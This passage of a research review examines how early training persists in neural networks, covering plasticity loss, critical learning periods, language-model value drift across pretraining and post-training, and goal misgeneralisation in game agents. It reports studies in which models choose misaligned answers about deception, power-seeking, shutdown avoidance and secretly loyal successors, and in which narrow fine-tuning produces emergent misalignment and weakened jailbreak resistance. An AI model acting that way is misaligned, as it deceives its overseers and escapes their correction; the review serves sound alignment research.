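- **Dead units.** A unit may output zero for every input. Training then can't adjust the weights leading into it, so part of the network goes unused.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make training unstable, or reduce the effect of each update.
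- **Collapsing features.** The network may represent different situations in almost the same way, which makes it hard to give them different values.

Researchers often find these faults together in networks that learn poorly, but it's unclear which are causes and which are symptoms. Klein and colleagues think that making many updates per step worsens the loss of plasticity but isn't its main cause, since agents that make few updates also lose plasticity.

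Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave a particularly thorough demonstration of plasticity loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a much simpler linear network, or worse.

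A simulated ant learning to walk had the same trouble. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although the task hadn't changed. By then most of the units in its network were inactive. The algorithm, PPO, doesn't keep a replay buffer, so repeated training on old experiences can't explain the collapse.

Here the order is almost the reverse of that in the priming experiment, because the early training went well and the ability to learn declined later. Early training can even help. When Dohare and colleagues taught a network 100 classes of pictures, five at a time, it did better at first than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. It fell behind only after about 40 classes, and finished 5% less accurate.

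Continual backpropagation, a remedy for networks' declining ability to learn, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks, so long training doesn't inevitably cause the decline.

### Blurred pictures and swapped labels

Vision networks provide better evidence on which early lessons last. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, started from the finding that children whose cataracts go untreated may never gain normal sight, even after later surgery. They trained networks to recognise objects in small pictures that were blurred at first, then trained every network for 160 more epochs (passes through the training pictures) on clear ones.

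If the blur lasted past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network did permanently worse, with up to three times as many errors. Blur that began after the first phase of rapid learning had little or no effect.

Achille and colleagues also trained networks on upside-down pictures, or with swapped labels that gave each object the wrong name. These networks soon recovered once the data were corrected, with no lasting harm. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though a network learns nothing about objects from noise. A network does learn something from blurred pictures, but this includes the false lesson that there is no fine detail to look for.

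The swapped labels are the closest thing in these experiments to a specific false belief, and the networks easily unlearned them. The blur affected the visual features on which all of a network's later learning depends.

Some of the damage from blur is also less permanent than it seemed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a learning rate that fell by 3% every epoch. After 60 epochs, the rate was 16% of its original value, so the network could change much less by the time it saw clear pictures. Resetting the rate to its starting value almost closed the gap. The equivalent in the household models would be giving a 60-year-old the gain of a 20-year-old.

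Achille and colleagues also found a critical period when the learning rate was constant, so a falling rate isn't the only cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports much the same behaviour in linear networks, whose units cannot go dead in this way, so dead units aren't necessary either. It links the behaviour to the number of layers and the structure of the data. Pawlak's remedy worked less well when only some kinds of object had been blurred. The network then kept confusing those objects with others, though its overall accuracy could still be high.

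### Causes and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the primacy bias is. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) keeps the original definition of overfitting to earlier experience, while *AltNet* (2025) treats the bias as one aspect of plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues distinguish the two. In their account, a network that has lost plasticity has trouble fitting its new training data, while one with a primacy bias may fit that data well but still do worse on new examples than a fresh network would. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to language models that improve mainly on problems they could already handle.

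The cause of plasticity loss is also unsettled. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a unified theory of the loss in reinforcement learning. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has clearly identified the mechanisms. They find that in PPO the extent of the loss depends significantly on how much the agent randomly varies its actions.

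Lyle and colleagues suggest that a network with a primacy bias keeps reusing its old features when it should replace them. To fix this, they stop the weights from growing and periodically raise the learning rate. They tested this on networks trained first on a tenth or half of a set of images, then on the whole set. With the fix, these networks ended up as accurate as those trained on the whole set from the start.

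The results for game-playing agents were less consistent. With many updates per step, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some games but made training unstable in others. It worked better when Lyle and colleagues stopped raising the rate after the early part of training. With few updates per step, repeatedly raising the rate did better than resets but about the same as letting it fall once.

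Resets also have drawbacks. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) warns that they can destroy useful structure the network has already learned. They can also fail if the agent hasn't yet discovered anything useful. Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than acting at random on very difficult tasks with a simulated dog, whereas rescaling allowed it to learn. *AltNet* alternates between two networks to avoid the drop in performance that follows a reset.

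### A lost ability or a lasting valuation?

A delivery robot that keeps turning left long after someone has moved its charger may have lost the ability to learn, or it may learn new routes as fast as ever and still prefer the left corridor. In the first case, more training data might not help, but a reset or a higher learning rate could. In the second case, we would have to find out why the preference lasts.

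The experiments on agents mostly show a lost or reduced ability to learn. The primed robot failed to learn to run at all, even towards the wrong goal, although running had earned a reward from the beginning. Dohare and colleagues' ant learned to walk well and then lost the skill, which doesn't suggest that it overweighted its early experience.

Runaway values are a different problem, because the agent's valuations really are wrong. But new experience usually lowers them, though slowly, so they aren't terminal valuations.

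None of these experiments on agents taught the agent to value something that was rewarded early in training but not later. The vision networks with swapped labels easily unlearned what they had learned early. However, their training supplied the right label for every picture, whereas an agent that acts on an outdated value estimate may never try the alternative that would correct it.

Klein and colleagues describe a technique called plasticity injection that could help separate the two cases. It freezes the agent's old network and adds the output of a new network, then subtracts the output of an identical copy:

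value = old network + new network − copy of the new network

At first the new network and its copy cancel out, so the agent's value estimates don't change. Only the new network then trains, which lets the agent learn afresh without erasing the values it has already learned. If the robot's value for the left corridor now fell quickly with each fruitless trip, and it began turning right, the obstacle had been the old network's loss of plasticity. If the value fell and the robot still turned left, the cause would have to be how it chooses its actions.

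## Do values a language model learns early survive later training?

The values a language model expresses at the end of training often resemble those it learned earlier, but this doesn't mean that early values are hard to change. A value might last because the model learned it first, because far more of the training text supported it, or because nothing in later training contradicted it. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary training, because pretraining comes first, uses far more text than post-training, and covers many subjects that post-training barely touches.

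The studies in this section measure models' answers, so "values" here means the positions and choices in those answers. Whether a model values anything for its own sake is a separate question.

### Weak signals in later training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' positions on contested topics changed during both stages. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to two Llama-3 models and two Qwen-3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral.

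Fine-tuning quickly moved the models from the positions they had after pretraining toward those in the new data. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the smallest Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often. Nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Neither dataset was designed to teach values, but 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

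Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed the models' values much less. Most of the changes Bhatia and colleagues list are 13 points or less, but one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points, so calling the change minimal, as they do, is a little strong.

They suspected that the data were responsible, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked the same side as better throughout. Training the model with an algorithm called DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised its support on immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it only partway toward opposition. With PPO, an older algorithm, support changed by no more than 2 points in either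 case.

PPO gives the model a reward for good answers but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started from. A number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the two, then

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

where the odds compare one kind of answer with another, and the reward gap is how much more reward the first kind earns. Suppose a fine-tuned model opposes a policy in 5% of its answers and supports it in the rest, and opposing answers now earn one more point of reward. If β is 1, the share of opposing answers rises to 12.5%. If β is 0.2, it rises to 89%. If the better answers are merely longer or more polite, the reward gap between the two positions is zero and the share stays at 5%, whatever the value of β.

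DPO builds on the same relationship without training a separate reward model. That relationship helps explain why DPO moved the model only part of the way when training against its existing position. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 50% share to 91%, but a 5% share only to 34%.

The values from fine-tuning therefore lasted because the preference data contained little that bore on them, and because some algorithms are designed to keep a model close to its starting point. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened PPO's penalty, the model's positions moved further. Neither cause has much to do with the values being learned early. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so these weren't the first values the models had learned. The result resembles the trials in which facts about inflation had no effect on firms in Uruguay, which probably knew the inflation rate already. In both cases, the lack of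 change doesn't show that the learner resists new information.

### Extra pretraining text about AI

Testing whether values from pretraining last requires changing the pretraining itself, which is expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it more likely to behave badly itself.

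The researchers generated millions of documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other it deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down. Some models were trained on one of these sets throughout pretraining, where it made up about 1% of the text. Others were trained on it only during midtraining (the last 9% of pretraining) or in a short extra stage at the end. Another model was trained with most text about AI filtered out.

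All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues tested them on questions with two answers. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned answer, the one that goes against what their developers intend.

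| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, as "an AI assistant" | After, as "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Well-behaved AI, very end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
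| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving AI, very end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

The last two columns differ only in how the instructions described the model. With the more demanding description, the model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large on questions from textbooks, for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

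The text about misbehaving AI made the model slightly worse at first when it was mixed in throughout pretraining. But after post-training, this model gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text (21% against 34%). When the same kind of text came only near the end, the rate stayed at about 42% even after post-training.

The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout had about ten times as much of this text as the other two, and had it much earlier, yet it ended up far better behaved. Simple accounts of persistence don't easily explain this. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They have no good explanation for why this model's misalignment fell sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on text about misbehaving AI. Chance may also have played a part, because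 they trained each model only once. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which ruled out repeats.

The results for text about well-behaved AI don't isolate timing either. Adding the text at the very end, before post-training, had the largest immediate effect, cutting misaligned answers to 0.9%. But after post-training, this model did slightly worse than the one given the text throughout. This could be because earlier lessons last better, or because the model given the text throughout had read more of it, about 5.5 billion tokens compared with half a billion for the late versions. For developers, the more useful finding may be that about a tenth as much text, added at the end, worked nearly as well.

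Post-training also did little to counter what these models had learned. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that its safety examples mostly covered refusing toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the test questions were about deception and power. OLMo-2, an existing open model of similar size, gave only 7.7% misaligned answers under the more demanding description. It differs from their models in many ways, but its score suggests that adding these documents isn't the only way to reach a low rate.

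### Holding the amount of data equal

A fair test of timing would give models the same data in different orders. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, they used only safe text. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusing harmful requests, and a marker that labelled harmful content.

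With the usual method of generating text, starting after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest models. After further training on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning was best only with a method that discards a draft when the model predicts the harmful-content marker.

A model that starts seeing safety data 60% of the way through training sees less of it than one that starts at zero. This difference makes the result more informative about quantity, because if quantity decided the outcome, the earliest start should have done best every time, and it did not. Sam and colleagues make the same point and argue that timing must matter beyond the total amount. Their results also count against the idea that earlier is always better.

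Two other studies did match the amounts. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) used music data in place of values. They trained small models on general web text, then on music, then on chemistry, and then measured how well the models could still predict music text. Each model saw the music data exactly once, but the models differed in how much of it was mixed into the web text and how much was left for the separate music stage.

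The more music a model had seen during pretraining, the worse it did on music just before the chemistry stage, but the better it retained what it had learned. The best final results came from splitting the data between the two stages, and because the total was fixed, the amount of data can't explain this.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues let every model train on music until it stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then did about equally well, but after the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had forgotten less.

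Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network, where the strength of each learned feature is the product of two weights. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so if both are zero, neither can change. Suppose a feature useful only for music has a strength of 10 in music text. Suppose also that the network learns only features whose average strength across its pretraining text is at least 0.1. If the text contains no music, the average is zero and the network never learns the feature. If 2% of the text is music, the average is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the network learns it.

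In the music stage, a network that has this music-only feature can build on it, while a network without it has to adapt features that it also uses for other text. Chemistry training then changes those shared features, which makes the network worse at music, but it doesn't change the music-only feature because chemistry text never activates it. In this model, early exposure protects a skill by changing where the network stores it. Real networks are less tidy, and it isn't clear that honesty has its own features, as musical notation might.

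Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran the most direct matched test on values. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had another model add short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging their content by these principles. One version of their model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining. For the second version, these documents were repeated in midtraining with the comments added, but the model was trained only on the comments, so both versions learned from the same text overall. Post-training was identical.

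The larger of the two models had 3 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted, it chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often when the comments appeared throughout training than when they were added late. For the smaller model, the difference was about 4 points. On difficult questions about the constitution, having the comments throughout gave the smaller model an advantage of about 7 points and the larger model 14. The larger model also ranked truthfulness and justice first when the comments appeared throughout, but learning and creativity first when they were added late.

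However, the late version did as well as the early one, or slightly better, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. So the timing of the comments affects the choices a model makes in a dilemma, but apparently not its readiness to refuse.

This is the best evidence that timing matters for values, but it can't show that the first part of training has any special influence. The "early" version was trained on the comments from beginning to end, so the experiment compares spreading them out with concentrating them at the end. Developers also lower the learning rate during midtraining, when the late version was trained on the comments, so each comment could change that version less. Pawlak found that a falling learning rate accounted for nearly all of the lasting damage from blurred pictures in vision networks, and it could account for some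 of the difference here.

The effect of the early values also depended on the later training. Minder and colleagues wrote the post-training answers in the same first-person style and based them on the same constitution. When they used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, the early version lost its particular advantage on the moral dilemmas. They conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant with the character the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

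Another test shows that some of what the model learns in pretraining survives post-training. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for that article. The early version still cited it about a fifth as often as it did after the full post-training. A model without the pretraining comments never cited the article, which had not appeared anywhere in its training.

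### A pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation of why post-training can seem superficial. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that a little further training tends to move them back towards their behaviour after pretraining. In their theory, this happens because pretraining uses so much more data.

They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. If you pull on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. Here the stiffness is the size of a dataset and the stretch is how much worse the model fits it after some new training:

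size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ constant

Suppose a model was trained on a trillion tokens of web text and a billion tokens of example conversations. A small amount of unrelated training should then damage its fit to the conversations roughly a thousand times as much as its fit to the web text.

This equation has no term for the order of training. Ji and colleagues derive it by treating all the data as one pool that the model must summarise in limited space. A model that learned from the conversations first and the web text second should therefore end up the same. If the theory is right, pretraining has a lasting influence because it is large, not because it comes first. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Feng and colleagues found that models with equal amounts of data retained it differently.

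Ji and colleagues' experiments support part of the theory. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then compared how hard it was to train an earlier version to match a later one and a later version to match an earlier one. Training toward the earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as a training error of 0.1719 against 0.1721. All three versions also came from the fine-tuning stage, so the test doesn't show a return to the pretrained state.

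In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. These results fit the idea that models are pulled back towards their pretrained behaviour. If more practice always made a lesson more durable, the models with more good examples should have deteriorated more slowly.

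It is less clear that the models were returning to their original behaviour. The second set of examples taught bad behaviour directly, so the models may simply have learned it. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not track elasticity throughout pretraining and post-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends their account to single training examples, proposing that those furthest from the model's predictions do most to trigger the return to original behaviour.

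### How quickly fine-tuning overwrites values

Brief training can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI.

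To study how this spreads, they made twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Each dataset contained 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion weights on one dataset at a time, then tested them on all twelve and on 240 other prompts from 29 subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was harmful and made sense.

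The bad behaviour spread widely, and more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model that had learned to give harmful medical tutoring was likely to give harmful finance tutoring too, but less likely to write a harmful summary.

Askin and colleagues then fine-tuned the misaligned models on good answers from one dataset at a time. In most cases this reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, even when the good answers came from a different subject and task. A few thousand examples could change a model's behaviour broadly and a similar number could reverse the change, so these models had not lost plasticity.

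This looks like strong recency weighting, but the model may have recovered easily because the good examples restored what it had learned before the harmful training, rather than teaching it good behaviour afresh. Askin and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, so much of the earlier training may have survived. Researchers could test this by checking whether a misaligned model needs fewer examples to recover than a model that has never learned good behaviour needs to learn it. A faster recovery would mean that the earlier learning had survived even while it had no visible effect on the model's answers.

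Extra pretraining text doesn't seem to prevent this kind of overwriting. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining their models on text about well-behaved AI did not protect them from emergent misalignment.

Even harmless training can have a similar effect. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure to the constitution gave no clear protection. The models also made worse choices in the moral dilemmas, although those trained on the comments throughout pretraining still did better than the rest. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on values.

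### Which explanation fits best?

The most widely supported explanation is that later training often contains little that would change the values in question. It explains why common preference datasets changed models little while clearly opposed answers changed them a lot, and why a few thousand harmful examples could change a model's choices when much larger amounts of ordinary chat data did not. It also fits the constitution experiment, in which early values showed up in the moral dilemmas only when post-training matched them.

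The amount of training data explains these results less well. It probably contributes to the pull that Ji and colleagues describe, but it gives the wrong prediction for the models trained on text about misbehaving AI and for the safety data that worked better when introduced later.

Learning something early does help it last somewhat, since music skills and some values lasted better when the same data was spread through pretraining than when it was saved for later. But nobody has shown that data from the beginning of pretraining has a more lasting effect than data from the middle. To test that, researchers would need to put the same documents in the first, middle or last fifth of pretraining, at the same learning rate, and train several models for each placement. They would then need to train the models directly against what the documents taught, at several strengths, and measure how much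 training it took to overturn it.

The later training in these experiments was also milder than what large developers now use. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and Minder and colleagues don't know whether the values they instilled early would survive it. They note that some developers use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A value that survives a few billion tokens of example conversations may not survive that much reinforcement learning, particularly if the rewards favour something else.

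## Can a trained agent keep valuing a means that no longer pays?

An agent that learns from reward will usually stop valuing a useless means if it continues to use that means and to learn. It can keep the old value if it avoids the evidence, if its training has ended, or if the means and the end always occur together.

### Keys and chests

Suppose an agent in a maze game earns a reward of 1 for opening a chest, and needs a key to do so. It has learned to collect keys because they open chests. It stores a value V for collecting a key, and after each key it revises that value as the delivery robot did, with a gain α of 0.1:

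V ← V + α(reward − V)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V. Starting from zero, V passes 0.9 after 22 keys that each lead to a chest.

Suppose someone changes the locks so that keys open nothing. If the agent keeps collecting keys, V falls from 1 to below 0.5 after seven keys, as the robot's estimate did after seven trips, and to below 0.1 after 22. The agent will switch as soon as V drops below the value of another action.

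Unwarranted avoidance lasts longer. Suppose a side door once led to a trap, so the agent values it at −1, and the door now leads to a reward of +1. After n visits its value is 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which becomes positive on the seventh visit. But while the value is negative, the agent goes through the door only when it explores at random. If it tries the door on 1% of its steps, seven visits take about 700 steps. If it never explores, it keeps avoiding the door because of the hot stove effect.

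In both examples the agent halves its error in seven visits, but it makes those visits right away when the option looks attractive. This simple learner therefore corrects its attraction to a useless means sooner than its avoidance of a good option, which is the asymmetry Denrell described.

Matters are different if every key in later training lies beside the chest it opens. Suppose the agent predicts its reward by adding a value for the key to a value for the chest, and corrects both using the same error:

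error = reward − (key value + chest value)

The prediction is right every time if the key has a value of 1 and the chest 0, if the chest has 1 and the key 0, or if each has 0.5. Because the error is zero in all these cases, the agent keeps whatever division it began with, and more training of this kind won't separate wanting keys from wanting chests. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. When one signal already predicts a reward, the animal learns little about a second signal that always accompanies it.

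An agent that places all its value on keys will fetch a lone key in a maze, as if it valued keys for their own sake. If it is still learning, it will start to correct this after a few such keys. Suppose one game in 50 contains a useless key and no chest. Each useless key removes a tenth of the key value, and the ordinary games that follow restore the lost value by adding equal amounts to the key and the chest. The key value therefore shrinks by 5% with each useless key. It falls below 0.1 after 45 useless keys, or about 2,250 games, while the chest value rises by the same amount.

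### Habits in animals and people

Psychologists use a standard procedure, the devaluation test, to find out whether an animal still works for a reward it no longer wants. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain its logic in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then devalues the food away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing produces no food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. If it presses less than before, it must be taking into account what pressing leads to, but if it presses just as much, it seems to be acting from habit. Rats usually press less if their training was moderate but persist if it was extensive.

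Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, kept testing rats past the point where the test normally stops. They trained 20 rats on two levers, each of which delivered sugar pellets only during its own signal of sound and light. They then made half of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as the others. They also chose the right lever for each signal, so they weren't merely confused. When the pellets returned, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others, but only after the opening minutes, once pellets had arrived, as expected of a cached value.

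The rats relied less on habit when the signals were unreliable. In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine made one of the two signals lead to a reward only half the time during the last three training sessions. The rats then pressed less for the spoiled food during that signal, but not during the reliable one. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* reports that rats ignored devaluation when a reward became available every 15 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 90 seconds.

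Extra training made mice keep pressing a lever even when pressing reduced their rewards. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press the lever for a sweet drink, with either two or seven days on the final schedule. Only the briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they were working for. The researchers then delivered the drink every 20 seconds without any pressing, but restarted the 20-second wait whenever a mouse pressed. The mice with more training pressed more and so received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more the next day.

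The update rule for keys can't explain this effect of extra training, because V is already close to its maximum after a few dozen rewards. The usual explanation is that animals have two systems, one that considers consequences and one that repeats what has worked, and that control shifts to the second with practice. Consistent with this, when Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area involved in habits, highly trained mice again responded to the change in the drink's value. The extra training had apparently not erased what the mice knew about the consequences of pressing.

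The evidence for people is much weaker. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did, but de Wit and colleagues failed to produce this effect in five experiments. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried again with 107 students, who pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds worth real money. They then saw a message saying that gold would now reduce their earnings. Students with three days of training cut back on gold as much as those with one day, and 77% of the longer-trained group fell into the cluster that responded most clearly to the change, compared with 56% of the other group.

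The students who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the message. Their apparent habit may have been the sensible pursuit of a reward they still valued. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments using a different test, in which responding began to prevent the reward. People with extensive training reduced their responding as much as people with less training.

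People do form habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants acted out of habit when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had time to think.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so agents that reached the coin also reached the end. Only the coin earned a reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting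 but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A few exceptions in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and more frequent random placement helped further. The standard agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be 2,000 levels in which the agent could miss the coin by running to the end. The exceptions don't have to include every coin position. In another replication, described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the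 last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and they went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within an area around the corner during training, agents kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese. A later study of similar mazes, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), checked that low-scoring agents were skilfully pursuing the wrong goal rather than getting lost.

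Langosco and colleagues also built a version of the key example. Their agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

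This may only look like a means that has become an end, because the agent had never encountered a surplus key in training and did no learning during the test. The worked example suggests that the agent would have stopped pursuing surplus keys if training had continued in the new mazes, but Langosco and colleagues did not test this.

It's also hard to say what such an agent values, because one part of it estimates values and another chooses actions, as in the robot experiments with SAC. In CoinRun, the estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot with the highest estimates. An agent's actions can therefore conflict with its value estimates, and correcting one might not correct the other.

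An agent can also be drawn to keys without having been rewarded for them in the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, could find its way across a grid described in text. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs when there was no door to unlock, and in 67% when the key lay on one of two equally short paths. It may have learned from ordinary text that keys in games are worth having. The attraction was fairly weak, since the model usually left the key alone when there was no door and took it most often when doing so added no steps.

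### Changing the order of training

These experiments don't show whether it matters which goal an agent learns first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one kind of object, such as a blue diamond. The other 96 learned one goal for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

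An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. But the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so pursuing them had never reduced its reward. The result shows that a value can survive later unrelated training, but not that it would survive training against it.

Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model like the one for keys and chests. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training adjusts both until the sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn.

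| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent gives a red cross half of its target value because it is red. The other half is then split between red and the cross shape, so the cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on red crosses alone. Blue diamonds and red crosses share no features, so training on them in either order leaves all four features at 0.5.

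The real agents followed this pattern. Those that first trained on red diamonds valued crosses much less than agents that trained only on red crosses, and reversing the training order made little difference when the goals had no feature in common. The agents also learned some features more easily than others, and shapes generally had more influence than colours.

The order in which agents learned their goals had only a small effect overall. Brown and Young fitted their model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a decoy object in the maze. It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 87.7% of the time. Accuracy was 87.1% for a version given both goals but not their order, and 77.3% for one given only the last goal. Including the earlier goal therefore improved the predictions much more than including the order. Brown and Young used the same type of network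 and learning algorithm for all the agents and trained each one only once.

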